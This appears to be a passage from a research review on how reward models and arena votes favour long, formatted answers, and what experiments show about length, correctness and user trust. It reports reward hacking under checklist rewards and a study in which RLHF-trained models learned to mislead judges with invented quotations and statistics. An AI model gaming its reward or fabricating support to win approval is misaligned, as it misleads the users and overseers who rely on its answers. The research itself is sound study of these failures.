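A biased scorer matters most once an assistant is trained on it. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured how a proxy score and a true score change as optimization increases. They needed a true score that they could compute for any number of answers, so they treated the scores of a large reward model, which they called the gold model, as true. They used the gold model to label which answer in each pair was better, and trained smaller proxy reward models on those labels. They then optimized against a proxy, by reinforcement learning or best-of-N selection, and tracked both scores.

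The proxy score kept rising. The gold score rose at first, reached a peak and then fell. The researchers expressed the gold score as a function of d, the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model. The fitted curves were

best-of-N: gold score = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: gold score = d(α − β log d)

where α reflects how much the optimization helps at the start and β how quickly the benefit wears off. These constants differ between the two methods and between proxies, and this β is unrelated to the price in the KL penalty. The best-of-N curve peaks at d = α/2β and is back at its starting level at twice that distance. The worked example in the theory section has the same form, since its change in task value is m(0.3 − 0.15m) and m is proportional to d. Larger proxy reward models, and proxies trained on more comparisons, reached higher gold scores.

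These experiments showed that the decline can follow a regular curve. They did not identify which features of the answers drove it.

### How much of the reward gain was length

Singhal and colleagues addressed that question for length. They used reinforcement learning to train assistants on the three reward models described above, starting from versions of Llama-7B, a small open model. They sorted the answers from before and after training into bands 20 tokens wide and compared average rewards within each band. Answers in the same band are nearly equal in length, so a gain in reward within a band can't come from more than a few extra tokens. The rest of the overall gain comes from answers shifting into longer bands.

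| | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average length before training | 100 tokens | 203 tokens | 59 tokens |
| Average length after training | 230 tokens | 257 tokens | 94 tokens |
| Total gain in reward | 0.82 | 0.89 | 0.94 |
| Share of the gain at equal length | 2% | 53% | 27% |

For WebGPT, nearly all of the improvement in reward came from longer answers. However, this estimate is based on little data, because the trained assistant's answers had become so long that few fell in the same length band as answers from before training. In a run with a stricter KL penalty, which kept the two sets closer in length, 15% of the improvement remained when answers of equal length were compared. The high equal-length share for Stack may also be partly due to the setup, since the starting answers were already close to the maximum length and the assistant had little room to gain reward by lengthening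 them.

This method attributes to length any change in reward that occurs when answers move to a longer band. If the 230-token answers contained useful facts that the 100-token answers left out, the reward for those facts counts as a length effect. The shares therefore show how little the answers improved at a given length, but not whether the longer answers were better.

### Training on length alone

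The same researchers also removed the learned reward model and rewarded nothing but length. They set a target of L tokens and used the reward

1 − |length/L − 1|

which is 1 at the target and falls off on either side. With the WebGPT target of 156 tokens, an answer of 78 tokens earns 0.5 whatever it contains. The KL penalty stayed in place. To compare the results, they used AlpacaFarm, a system in which 12 simulated annotators, all built on OpenAI's models, choose between two answers.

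| Win rate against the starting model | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on the learned reward model | 58% | 58% | 63% |
| Trained on length only | 56% | 59% | 64% |
| Longest of eight answers, no training | 48% | 57% | 52% |

A reward that ignored the question did about as well as a reward model trained on thousands of comparisons. The last row of the table suggests that a preference for length among the simulated annotators would not fully explain this. On WebGPT, the longest of eight answers from the starting model averaged 141 tokens and lost slightly more often than it won. Answers from the model trained on length averaged only 118 tokens but won 56% of the time. Singhal and colleagues suggest that the KL penalty explains the difference. Repetitive filler is improbable under the starting model and so is heavily penalized, which makes more descriptive writing a better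 way to reach the target length. When they removed the penalty, answers on WebGPT grew to 167 tokens and the win rate fell to 53%.

The WebGPT runs also give a rough idea of how much the extra text helped. The run with the learned reward model produced answers of 230 tokens, nearly twice as long as those from the length-only run, and its win rate was two points higher.

Liu and colleagues found smaller increases in length in a more recent run. They trained two small assistants on RM-Mistral-7B, which has a strong length bias and was the reward model that agreed least with the voters in Arena-StyleConflict. Qwen3-4B went from 274 to 331 words per answer, an increase of 21%, and Llama-3.2-3B went from 301 to 318, an increase of 6%. Claude Sonnet 5 judged the quality of the answers on a ten-point scale. Qwen3-4B's score barely changed, from 4.24 to 4.29, while Llama-3.2-3B's rose from 3.85 to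 4.02.

### A few biased pairs

A reward model can also pick up format preferences from a very small part of its training data. Zhang and colleagues removed all comparisons that contained bold text or lists from a training set, then added back a few pairs in which the formatted answer won. The reward model favored lists in 51% of test cases without any such pairs, in 71.5% when about one pair in 700 rewarded a list, and in 77.5% when about one in 140 (0.7% of the data) did. For bold text, about one pair in 700 raised the preference only from 57.5% to 61%, but about one in 140 raised it to 88%.

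Zhang and colleagues then trained assistants on biased reward models. Biased pairs made up between 1.4% and 2.1% of the data for these runs, somewhat more than before, so the experiment doesn't directly show what happens to an assistant when the share is below 1%. The assistants came to use more of the formatting that their reward model favored. In one set of runs, the starting model already used bold text and lists heavily, and training increased that use even with the reward model that had seen no formatted answers.

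The training method also affected formatting. In offline training, the assistant learns from one batch of answers that the starting model wrote. In online training, it keeps writing new answers, and the reward model keeps scoring them. After a first online round with 20,000 prompts, the assistant's formatting was about as heavy as after offline training on 60,000, and further rounds made it heavier. Each round starts from answers with more bold text and lists than the last, so heavily formatted answers become common enough for the next round to reinforce them. Zhang and colleagues also note that training can add formatting more easily than it can improve content.

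### Checklists as rewards

Many builders now use checklists instead of a single overall score, particularly for medical and scientific questions. Each question's checklist lists things a good answer should do, such as naming at least three symptoms, and gives each item a weight. A second model, the verifier, marks each item as met or unmet. If all weights are positive, the reward is the weight of the items met divided by the total weight. With weights of 5, 3 and 2, an answer that meets the first and third items earns 0.7. Adding a sentence that meets the second item raises the reward to 1, with no deduction for the added length.

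Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, another small open model, on such checklists. They classified the items for 500 medical questions and found that 90.2% of the weight rewarded the presence of something, such as a fact, a disclaimer or a feature of style. Only 8.6% depended on the absence of errors or unwanted content. This imbalance is hard to avoid because it is much easier to list the facts an answer should include than all the ways it might go wrong.

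During training, answers to the medical questions grew from 2,086 to 5,778 characters, or very roughly from 350 to 950 words. The share of presence items the assistant met, by weight, rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, while its score on the absence items fell from 51.6% to 49.6%. When the researchers followed individual questions through training, longer answers tended to meet more presence items (a correlation of 0.53), but length had no relation to results on the absence items. Answers that met more presence items also contained more false claims. The share of claims that were false stayed about the same, but the answers made many more claims.

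Three leading models then compared the answers from before and after training. They preferred the trained assistant on 85.8% of questions when given the checklist, but preferred the original on 78.4% without it. On a seven-point scale, judges without the checklist scored the trained assistant's answers higher for completeness, which rose from 4.6 to 5.6. Their scores fell from 4.9 to 4.0 for factual correctness, from 5.7 to 2.8 for conciseness and from 4.9 to 3.9 for overall quality.

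The results above come from the stronger of two verifiers, which reduced the problem but didn't remove it. With the weaker one, the assistant increasingly earned credit by mistake, for example by supplying only one of the two things an item required, and overall quality fell about twice as much. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) starts from the same reversal and studies how the items are added up, since a weighted sum lets an answer make up for failing one item by meeting others.

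The reversal may not simply mean that the answers got worse. The judges without a checklist were instructed to rate conciseness and to score a long list with several errors below a shorter, fully accurate answer. Judges with different instructions might have valued the added completeness more highly. On HealthBench, a separate set of medical conversations with checklists written by physicians, the trained assistant's score rose from 0.21 to 0.31, while overall quality without the checklist fell only from 4.6 to 4.4. Mahmoud and colleagues also stress that the link between presence items and length is a correlation. They did not train on a checklist with a different balance of items to see whether the answers stayed shorter.

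### From scores to users

A bias in a reward model shows which way training pushes an assistant, but not how much the assistant's behavior will change. Most of the experiments in this section used open models with 8 billion parameters or fewer. The reward models behind the leading commercial assistants are private, so outsiders can't run the same tests on them.

These experiments don't show whether longer answers harm users, because nobody in them tried to use the answers. A reader who gets 950 words about a medical problem instead of 350 may find a warning that the short answer left out, or may give up before reaching it. Rewards and win rates would not measure either outcome.

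In most of the training experiments, the "true" score also came from a model. Gao, Schulman and Hilton used a larger reward model, Singhal and colleagues used simulated annotators, and Mahmoud and colleagues used a panel of three language models. When a judge shares the reward model's bias, added length looks like an improvement, and the experiment understates the problem. This is a realistic danger, given how strongly GPT-4 Turbo favored bold text and lists. A judge instructed to value brevity can err in the other direction. The human judgments in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* avoid this dependence on models, but most came from paid participants reading answers to other people's questions.

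## Votes in public model comparisons

Public comparison sites, known as arenas, collect judgments from the people who asked the questions. On Arena, which began in 2023 as Chatbot Arena, a user types a request and sees answers from two unnamed models side by side. The user can pick either answer, call a tie or mark both as bad, and the site then names the models. According to Arena's *FAQ*, only votes on anonymous pairs count toward the public rankings.

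### From votes to a ranking

Arena turns the votes into ratings by fitting a Bradley–Terry model, as reward models do, but it estimates a strength for each AI model instead of each answer. Arenas often report these ratings on a scale like the one in chess, where a 400-point lead means ten-to-one odds of winning. A model that leads by 100 points should win 64% of the time. Two models' ratings can be compared even if the models have never been compared directly, provided that both have faced some of the same opponents.

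As with a reward model's score, a model's rating can rise just because its answers look thorough.

### Style control

By August 2024 this had become a practical worry. The small model GPT-4o mini ranked surprisingly high, and Anthropic's Claude models ranked lower than many users' experience suggested. LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024), from the research organization that then ran the site, introduced an adjustment called style control. It adds the difference in style between the two answers to the formula:

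P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(s(A) − s(B) + γz)))

Here s(A) and s(B) are the strengths of the two models, z is the difference in style, and γ is the weight that best fits the votes. LMSYS measured style by the number of tokens, headings, bold passages and lists, each with its own weight. For each feature, it divided the difference between the two answers' counts by the sum of those counts, then normalized the result. Before normalization, a 20-token difference gives a value of 0.33 for answers of 20 and 40 tokens, but only 0.02 for answers of 500 and 520 tokens.

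The fit can separate a model's strength from its style because each model's answers vary in length. Suppose model A usually writes more than model B and wins most of their comparisons. If A wins only half the time when their answers are equally long, the fit attributes A's advantage to length and gives the two models similar strengths.

The idea came from length-controlled AlpacaEval, which Dubois and colleagues published earlier in 2024. AlpacaEval is an automatic test in which a language model, not a person, chooses between answers. The length-controlled version fits a regression to those choices and estimates how often a model would win if both answers were equally long. It divides the difference in length by the standard deviation of such differences, then applies a function that levels off. A lead of one standard deviation counts as 0.76 and a lead of two counts as 0.96, so length beyond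 that adds almost nothing.

On Arena, length affected votes far more than formatting did. Length had a weight of 0.249, compared with 0.031 for lists, 0.024 for headings and 0.019 for bold text. Between equally strong models, a normalized length difference of one unit therefore corresponds to a 56% win rate for the longer answer. When LMSYS left length out of the fit, the weight for lists rose to 0.111, because long answers also tend to contain lists. After adjusting for all four features, GPT-4o mini fell from 6th to 11th and Grok-2 mini from 6th to 18th, while Claude 3 Opus rose from 16th to 10th.

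Arena still publishes its text, vision, search and document rankings both with and without style control. Its *Leaderboard Changelog* records that the site made the version without style control the default for search in August 2025, because style affected votes differently there, which implies that the adjusted version was the usual default. In May 2026 the site began to count votes from ordinary chats that it had turned into comparisons, and found two more biases in them. Users favored the answer on the left, and a model did better when the earlier replies in the chat came from its own company. Arena added a term for each bias to the fit that produces the rankings.

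### What length and accuracy are worth to voters

Style control estimates a single weight for each feature, as if all voters had the same taste, and doesn't account for whether answers are correct. *The Value of Personalization in Large Language Model Responses* (Fradkin, Si and Zervas, 2026) addresses both limitations, using 128,317 English-language comparisons from Arena that cover 105 models and date from the summer of 2024 and from April to July 2025. A language model, GLM 5.2, scored every answer's factual accuracy from 0 to 10. About 40% of answers received a 10, and the average was 7.5.

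The researchers then estimated a utility for each answer, a number for how much a given user would like it. Utility is the total value of thirteen style features plus a constant for the model that wrote the answer, minus a penalty for inaccuracy. The weights vary by request and by user. If the user doesn't reject both answers, a lead in utility, measured in logits, gives the same chance of winning as an equal lead in reward-model score.

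The estimates below are for a user with average tastes and an average request, with everything else about the two answers equal.

| Comparison | Lead in utility | Win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect accuracy (10) against a score of 7 | 0.29 | 57% |
| Perfect accuracy against a score of 6 | 0.41 | 60% |
| A score of 7 against a score of 3 | 1.0 | 73% |
| One standard deviation longer | 0.39 | 60% |
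| With a table against without | 0.16 | 54% |

Accuracy has the largest effect overall, mostly because voters almost never choose an answer that scored 0. Among reasonably good answers, length can matter more. An answer that scored 7 but is one standard deviation longer than a perfect one gains 0.39 logits for length and loses 0.29 for accuracy. That leaves it 0.10 logits ahead, so it should win slightly more than half the time.

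One standard deviation is a large difference in length, however. Fradkin and colleagues measured length by the logarithm of the token count. A tenth of the answers had fewer than about 81 tokens, and a tenth had more than about 1,700. If the logarithms are roughly normally distributed, an answer one standard deviation longer has about three times as many tokens. At that rate, doubling an answer's length would raise its win rate to only about 56%.

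Two features of the accuracy scores complicate the comparison with length. GLM 5.2 had instructions to ignore helpfulness, so a correct answer with no explanation could score 10, as "3" did in one example asking for the cube root of 27. Some of the estimated value of length may therefore come from useful information that the shorter answer left out. Unlike token counts, the scores also contain errors. When Claude Opus 4.8 also rated a sample, the two models put an estimated 81% of answers in the same broad band (low, middle or high), but their ratings often differed in the middle band. Such random errors tend to make accuracy look less important to voters than it is.

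Even with perfect scores, votes could reward accuracy only when voters notice it. Someone who asks a question often can't tell which of two plausible answers contains the mistake.

### How much tastes differ

Users differ considerably from these averages. The weight on length has a mean of 0.39 and a standard deviation of 0.30 across users, which implies that 9% prefer shorter answers. For emoji, the mean is 0.10 and the standard deviation is 0.99, so 46% of users dislike them even though the average user mildly likes them. Tables are also divisive, with 42% of users preferring an answer without one. An estimated 16% of users give no weight to judged accuracy, but a model in which 10% mildly prefer less accurate answers fits the data about equally well.

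These percentages may not describe fixed groups of people. Arena links only some votes to the same voter, and the estimates don't use those links. Fradkin and colleagues infer the spread in preferences from the overall pattern of choices, so one person who wants a brief answer today and a detailed one tomorrow would add to it just as two people with different tastes would. Preferences also vary with the request, and for some kinds the longer answer's win rate rises from 60% to 66%. Accuracy counts for less where winning answers tend to be long and heavily formatted, and there a perfect answer beats one with a score of 7 only 54% of the time.

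If tastes persist, an assistant could do better by adapting to each user than by adopting the length that wins most votes. The researchers simulated this by giving Gemini 2.5 Pro up to four plain instructions based on a user's tastes, such as a preference for concise answers. Based on the estimated utilities, the adapted answers would win 68% of the time under that user's tastes but 49% under average tastes. Nobody voted on the new answers. Links account for 42% of the gain, and a link raises an answer's estimated utility whether or not it works.

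### The French votes

Compar:IA, an arena the French government launched in 2024, provides evidence from another language and a later period. Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent (2026) analyzed 137,113 votes on 116 models from the arena's July 2026 data in *What Wins a Vote?*. They dropped ties and measured only the text visible when the user voted, since some conversations continued afterward.

They reported how the odds of winning change with each standard deviation of difference in a feature. If two answers are otherwise evenly matched, a 19% increase in the odds raises the win rate from 50% to 54%. All the estimates in the table adjust for which model wrote each answer. Those in the last column come from the 127,092 votes that had every measurement.

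| Feature | Alone | With the other formatting held fixed | With length and language also held fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bold text | +27.0% | +19.0% | +11.0% |
| Headings | +22.3% | +9.1% | +6.8% |
| Lists | +16.8% | +6.6% | +1.7% |
| Emoji | +8.8% | +3.5% | +3.3% |
| Code blocks | +4.8% | +0.8% | +2.4% |

How important a feature appears depends heavily on which other features are in the fit. Longer answers tend to have more bold text and more lists, so the same votes can support a large effect for any one of these features when it is tested alone. The figure for bold text falls from 20.4% to 11.0% even when the researchers use the same votes for both estimates, so the smaller sample doesn't explain the decline. They advise against reading any of the figures as the effect of adding that feature to an otherwise unchanged answer.

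Length raised the odds by 8.3% in the full fit, less than bold text did. This doesn't necessarily contradict the Arena results, because the studies measure length differently. Zilinskas and colleagues used the difference in token counts, so 200 extra tokens count the same in a short answer as in a long one. When they split the votes by answer length, a standard deviation of extra length raised the odds by 44.6% for shorter answers and 6.3% for longer ones. The typical answer was 691 tokens long, and voters apparently gave little credit for making long answers longer. Variety of vocabulary had a 16.8% association, larger than that of length or bold text, and was almost unrelated to length.

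Bold text also mattered less in longer conversations. In the full fit, it raised the odds by 15.8% when the user voted after one request, but by only 3.1% after two or more. Perhaps people rely less on appearance once they have seen how a model responds to a follow-up. But users choose whether to continue, and those who do may have different needs or have received different answers from the start.

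### Bias or completeness

Adjusting for all these features moves 36 of the 116 models in the French ranking by ten or more places. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, which formats heavily, falls 48 places, and GPT-5.3, which is more concise, rises 43. The site's own style control had similarly large effects in late July 2026, moving GPT-5.3 from 47th to first and Mistral Medium from second to 28th.

Whether the adjusted ranking is better depends on why style correlates with votes. The adjustment removes a bias if voters are simply impressed by long, well-formatted answers, but if better models write fuller and clearer answers, it penalizes them for doing so. LMSYS acknowledged this problem when it introduced the method, giving the example of a reasoning question, where a step-by-step explanation can make an answer both longer and better.

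Zilinskas and colleagues compared the French rankings with seven outside capability benchmarks, which don't reward presentation in the same way. On the broadest, the Epoch Capabilities Index, the rank correlation was 0.72 for the raw ranking, 0.70 after adjusting for formatting, and 0.64 after the full adjustment. The formatting adjustment slightly lowered the correlation on all seven benchmarks, and the full adjustment lowered it on six. None of these changes is statistically clear, because each benchmark shares only 10 to 38 models with the arena. The Epoch comparison also leaves out GPT-5.3 and Mistral Medium, which moved so much on the live site.

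These results don't support the claim that style control brings a ranking closer to capability, but they are too uncertain to show that it makes the ranking worse. The benchmarks are also an imperfect standard, because difficult science and programming problems don't measure whether someone with an everyday question got a usable answer. A ranking could agree less with the benchmarks and still serve ordinary users better.

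More votes of the same kind won't show whether longer, well-formatted answers win because of their presentation or their content. That takes an experiment that changes the presentation and keeps the content the same, which both LMSYS and the French researchers call for. Bharadwaj and colleagues came close to this by showing human judges rewritten pairs of answers. Most judges rejected the padded version of an answer but preferred the more structured one. If arena voters are similar, padding alone is unlikely to explain why longer answers win, and part of the advantage probably comes from what the extra text contains. The preference for structure seems to be more than a by-product of better content, though it may still be reasonable if structure makes an answer easier to use. Votes can't show whether longer answers are more correct.

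For now, it seems sensible to publish both rankings, as Zilinskas and colleagues recommend and Arena does for text. A large gap between a model's two positions shows that its rank depends on how one treats presentation.

### A model tuned for votes

Arena rankings bring publicity, so companies have a reason to tune models for them. In April 2025 Meta released Llama 4 Maverick for anyone to download, but it had entered a different version, labeled "experimental", on Arena. Arena said Meta should have made clearer that this version was "a customized model to optimize for human preference" (statement reproduced in Willison, 2025). Arena released more than 2,000 of the model's comparisons for public review, arranged to add the downloadable version, and changed its policies.

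The same month, Arena tested a broader form of style control that also counted emoji and classified the tone of each answer. The experimental Llama model and Grok-3 dropped in rank under this adjustment, while the plainer Claude 3.7 rose. Very positive answers had beaten neutral ones 64% of the time. Presentation seems to have contributed to the experimental model's position, although it is hard to separate appeal from quality with this analysis, as with other forms of style control. The case doesn't show that Meta trained specifically for length, but it is close to what Manheim and Garrabrant call adversarial Goodhart.

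A company can also benefit from voters' tastes without training on them. Arena lets developers test unreleased models under code names, and according to its FAQ, companies try many variants to find the best one. Choosing the variant with the most votes is a form of best-of-N selection, so the winner reflects voters' tastes and some luck. Since September 2025, Arena has marked the score of a model tested this way as preliminary until the model receives enough new votes after its release.

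### Waiting, price and what happens next

An arena vote also leaves out most of the drawbacks of a long answer. Arena users pay nothing, so a voter has no reason to prefer the cheaper of two equally good answers. Fradkin and colleagues could measure neither cost nor waiting time, so they can't tell from their utilities how much longer a user would wait for a better answer.

The *SEAL Showdown Technical Report* (2025) from Scale AI, a company that supplies training data, describes an arena inside a chat application, which occasionally asks users to compare their current model's answer with another's. An answer 2,000 tokens longer than its rival won 67% of the time, and one 2,000 tokens shorter won 20%. The company also recorded loading time, and in a statistical fit that included it along with length and formatting, slower answers were more likely to win.

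Scale AI suggests that people may take a longer wait as a sign of a more careful answer, but allows that something unmeasured could explain the pattern. The design of the comparison may also contribute. Both answers appear at the same time, and a voter who wants to read both has to wait for the slower one, so picking the faster answer saves no time. A customer who uses only the faster model would save time on every request, so the finding doesn't show that users of an ordinary assistant would welcome a slower one.

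The vote also comes before the user has done much with the answer, but Arena now collects some evidence about what users do next. In June 2026 it launched Agent Arena, which ranks models on longer tasks using signals such as whether users download the resulting files, express disapproval or ask for another try. These signals are closer to task success than a vote on appearance, but they are still proxies. For example, until September 2026, the site's score for how well a model follows corrections counted only whether it fixed a mistake after the user pointed it out, so a model that made more mistakes had more chances to earn credit, and one that got things right the first time earned none.

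## Experiments on length, formatting and task success

Votes don't show whether longer answers are more correct or help people more. Researchers can test correctness by marking answers against known solutions, and usefulness by giving people a task and checking how well they do it. Researchers have studied correctness much more, because a computer can mark thousands of answers in the time a person needs to read a few.

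### How length can change correctness

Extra text can make an answer more accurate if the model writes it before its conclusion. A language model does a roughly fixed amount of computation for each token, and it can use everything it has already written when it chooses the next one. To multiply 47 by 36, it can write that 47 × 30 is 1,410 and 47 × 6 is 282, and then add the two. If it must give the product immediately, it has to do all the work within a few tokens. An explanation written after the answer can't improve the answer, though it may help the reader check it.

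Extra text also creates more chances for error. If each claim in an answer has a 98% chance of being true, independently of the others, an answer with 10 claims has an 82% chance of being free of errors, and one with 40 claims has only a 45% chance. But the longer answer is more likely to include the fact the user needed. Which one scores better depends on whether the marking rewards coverage or penalizes mistakes, as it did for the checklist-trained assistant that Mahmoud and colleagues studied.

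Many current models reason in a separate stream, so a short visible answer doesn't necessarily mean the model skipped steps. In *Feedback Indices to Evaluate LLM Responses to Rebuttals* (2026), GPT-5's median answer in one multiple-choice scenario shrank from 385 characters at the lowest reasoning setting to 184 at the highest, while the smaller GPT-5 nano's grew from 298 to 393. If a model has no separate reasoning stream, an instruction to be brief shortens its reasoning as well as its answer.

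### Brief answers from large models

Hakim (2026) found a large gain from brevity in *Brevity Constraints Reverse Performance Hierarchies in Language Models*. Hakim gave 1,485 problems from five standard tests of math, science, reading and common sense to 31 models released between 2023 and 2025. On 115 of the problems (7.7%), models with at most 10 billion parameters beat models with at least 70 billion by more than five percentage points.

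Hakim then prompted three small and four large models to answer those 115 problems briefly, for example by solving a math problem in under 50 words. The large models' median answer length fell from 197 tokens to 78, and their accuracy rose from 40.2% to 66.5%. When they were told to give only the final answer, accuracy was 61.7%, so a little reasoning seems to have helped.

The 26-point gain applies only to the selected problems. Hakim didn't try the brief prompts on the other 1,370, where shorter working might have lowered accuracy. If brevity made no difference on those, accuracy over the whole set would rise by about two points.

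Some of the gain is probably regression to the mean. A model can miss a problem it would normally solve because of a quirk in the prompt's wording. Selecting the problems on which large models did unusually badly captures many of these accidental misses, so almost any new prompt will appear to help. The selection also favored problems on which small models had been lucky, and their accuracy fell by 3.1 points under the brief prompts. Hakim could have measured this effect by testing a reworded prompt that didn't ask for brevity, or by running the brief prompts on all the problems, but did neither. Hakim does call the narrowing of the gap between large and small models an upper bound, but attributes this to the choice of four large models that had done worse on these problems than large models in general.

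The brief prompts also changed the answer format. For multiple-choice questions, the original prompt contained only the question and the word "Answer", while the brief one included an instruction to give the letter and one sentence of explanation. A program searched each response for the chosen option and marked the response wrong if it found none. Some of the improvement may therefore come from answers being easier to mark, although a manual check of 200 responses found that the program read 98.5% of them correctly.

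The results for BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about short passages, are consistent with this. It was the only one of the five tests whose original prompt specified the form of the answer, and the only one on which the brief prompt did not narrow the gap between large and small models. Hakim argues that elaboration is useful on these questions because they require the model to combine information from several sentences. On two other tests the large models overtook the small ones, but those reversals are based on only 13 and 11 problems.

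Long answers may well have caused some of the errors, but the experiment doesn't show how many. None of the four large models had a separate reasoning stream, so the size of the effect may also be quite different for current assistants.

### Wordy answers and worked steps

*Brevity is the Soul of Inference Efficiency* (2026), from DatologyAI, a company that curates training data, separates general wordiness from step-by-step reasoning in small models that answer questions about images. It compares a concise model trained on the company's curated data with two others. One was trained on the uncurated data and wrote somewhat longer answers without reasoning in steps. The other, Qwen3.5, reasons in steps. Its 4-billion-parameter version averaged 1,284 tokens per answer, compared with about 33 for the concise model.

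The wordy model without reasoning was less accurate than the concise one in all eight groups of tasks, at both sizes compared. DatologyAI concludes that generic verbosity adds no accuracy. But the two models were also trained on different data, and the concise one was about 18 points more accurate even when the company compared answers of equal length. Its advantage therefore shows mainly that its curated data were better. Extra words may still be useless, but the comparison doesn't test how accuracy would change if the same model wrote more.

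Step-by-step reasoning helped on some tasks. At 2 billion parameters, Qwen3.5 beat the concise model by at least two points in four of the eight groups, and by 17 points in math. At 4 billion, it did so only in reading text and documents, while the concise model won by at least two points in four groups. Averaged over all the tests, the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 was still slightly more accurate, at 70.4% against 69.1%, but it used about forty times as many tokens.

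The benefit appears to shrink as models grow, but the evidence comes from two sizes of small model, and the larger Qwen3.5 also wrote more than seven times as much as the smaller one. Extending the trend to leading assistants would be unwise. Even at 4 billion parameters, in every group, Qwen3.5 solved more than a quarter of the problems that the concise model missed, so the reasoning produced answers that the concise model couldn't.

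The image captions show the trade-off between coverage and error. At 2 billion parameters, Qwen3.5 named the required object in 80% of cases, compared with 67% for the concise model. On a second test, which checks whether reference captions support a caption's claims, Qwen3.5 passed 80% of the time and the concise model 90%. The models' average scores are similar, but Qwen3.5 would better suit a blind user who wants to know everything in a picture, and the concise model would better suit an editor who must avoid false details.

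A required output format can matter as much as length. In one test, models had to mark points in an image using coordinates inside a fixed kind of tag. The larger Qwen3.5 scored 25 points below the concise model and got wrong 73% of the examples that the concise model got right. DatologyAI suspects that the model abandoned correct coordinates as it reasoned. It may also have had trouble with the tags, since the wordy model without reasoning largely failed to produce valid coordinates on related tasks. A low score under a strict format may therefore reflect a failure to follow the format rather than a wrong answer, but either failure would matter to an operator whose software needs that format.

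### Longer explanations and readers' confidence

Whether an answer helps depends on its accuracy and on whether the reader decides to rely on it. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) tested how length affects that decision. They showed 179 people a series of questions, each with a model's answer and explanation, and asked how likely the answer was to be correct. The explanations came in three lengths. For GPT-3.5, the long ones had a median of 115 words and the short ones 34. The shortest gave no reasons, only the answer and how sure the model was, in about nine words.

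People were more confident in an answer after a long explanation than after a short one, and least confident when they saw no explanation. But the longer explanations didn't help them tell right answers from wrong ones. Given a correct and an incorrect answer picked at random, participants were more confident in the correct one 54% of the time with long explanations and 57% with nine-word ones, compared with 50% for guessing. The researchers found moderate evidence of no real difference between the long and short explanations on this measure.

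The models' internal probabilities did much better on this measure, at about 75%, so the models had useful information that their long explanations didn't convey. When Steyvers and colleagues looked only at cases where the stated certainty happened to match the model's internal confidence, people were better at recognizing which answers to trust. A few accurate words about uncertainty evidently helped them more than additional explanation did.

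Most participants knew little about the subjects, and in the multiple-choice experiments they followed the model's answer 82% of the time. An expert might use a long explanation to find a mistake. The researchers also chose questions that the models answered correctly only about 50% to 63% of the time. Current assistants are right much more often on ordinary questions, so extra confidence in them is more often justified, but readers would still have trouble spotting the remaining errors.

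Other experiments compared giving people an explanation with giving them none, so both the length and the content of what they read differed. In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026), 28 people tried to predict how a model would answer follow-up questions. Explanations raised their confidence from 3.2 to 4.4 on a five-point scale, but their accuracy only from 61.4% to 63.4%. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026), explanations made people rely more on a model's predictions, largely when those predictions were wrong, and did not make their decisions more accurate overall. People took longest to decide after the most persuasive explanations, even though timing began only after the full text had appeared.

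The small study *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) also found no improvement from explanations. Its 27 participants first saw a prediction and then an explanation of it. When the prediction was wrong, they decided correctly about 34% of the time both before and after the explanation. When the prediction was right, their accuracy went from 65% to 62%, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

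If long explanations make people more confident in an answer whether or not it is right, raters will tend to reward length even when it doesn't improve accuracy. The confidence that Steyvers and colleagues measured resembles what a rater feels when choosing the more convincing of two answers.

### Approval without correctness

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) reports an earlier experiment on the effects of training a model on such judgments. The researchers trained small models to answer questions about long passages and to write computer programs. For the passages, they used two reward models, one based on votes from Chatbot Arena and one on people's judgments of answers to this kind of question. For the programs, they rewarded passing the two simplest tests, because the people who later judged them mostly relied on a few simple tests of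 their own. Judges had three minutes to check each answer about a passage and ten minutes to check each program.

| Task and reward | Change in approval | Wrong answers accepted before training | Wrong answers accepted after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passages, Arena votes | +9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Passages, task-specific judgments | +6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Programs, simplest tests | +14.3 points | 29.6% | 47.9% |

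Correctness barely changed in any of the three cases. The trained models had become better at defending wrong answers, by inventing quotations or statistics and by making arguments that no longer contradicted themselves. Their faulty programs were harder to read but passed the human judges' tests more often.

When Wen and colleagues rewarded true correctness instead, the models became more accurate and misled people far less often. This suggests that the reward caused the problem, not the training method. The experiment didn't vary length, so it doesn't show that longer answers caused the higher approval. The time limit probably made the effect larger, because hardly anyone could read a typical passage of about 5,000 tokens in three minutes. But few raters or users take their time checking answers, and an arena voter may spend a minute on both answers.

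### What people read and catch

Friedman, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Not Too Short, Not Too Long*, tested whether the length of an answer affects people's ability to catch mistakes in it. They showed 24 professionals 15 reasoning problems with answers from GPT-5, and asked whether each answer was correct. In seven of the answers, the researchers had changed the conclusion to a wrong one but left the reasoning intact. People caught an estimated 54% of the errors in medium-length answers, 25% in short ones and 31% in long ones.

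This is thin evidence that a middle length works best, although the idea is plausible, since a very short answer gives the reader little to check and a long one takes more effort. Each problem came with an answer of only one length, so the errors in the medium-length answers may have been easier to spot. There were also only seven errors in all, an average of two or three per length. The "long" answers had at most 150 words, which is short for a current assistant.

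Many readers don't check the text in detail. *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (2025) included an attention test hidden inside an explanation, and 87% of the people who saw it missed it. In those cases the AI agreed with a choice the person had already made, on the easiest problem in the study, so there was little reason to read on. People also decided in roughly half the time when the AI agreed with them. Users may read a surprising answer closely but skim one that confirms what they thought, so a caveat in the fifth paragraph is most likely to go unread when the reader already feels sure.

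### Understanding and finishing a task

The most direct test would randomly assign people a short or long version of the same answer, then measure their task success, time and comprehension. Such experiments are rare. *HARP* (2026) describes a platform for this kind of research and includes a plan for one such experiment. Participants would work from a product document with help from an assistant that writes short, medium or long answers, in technical or plain language, and would then take a comprehension test. As of July 2026, the researchers had not begun collecting data.

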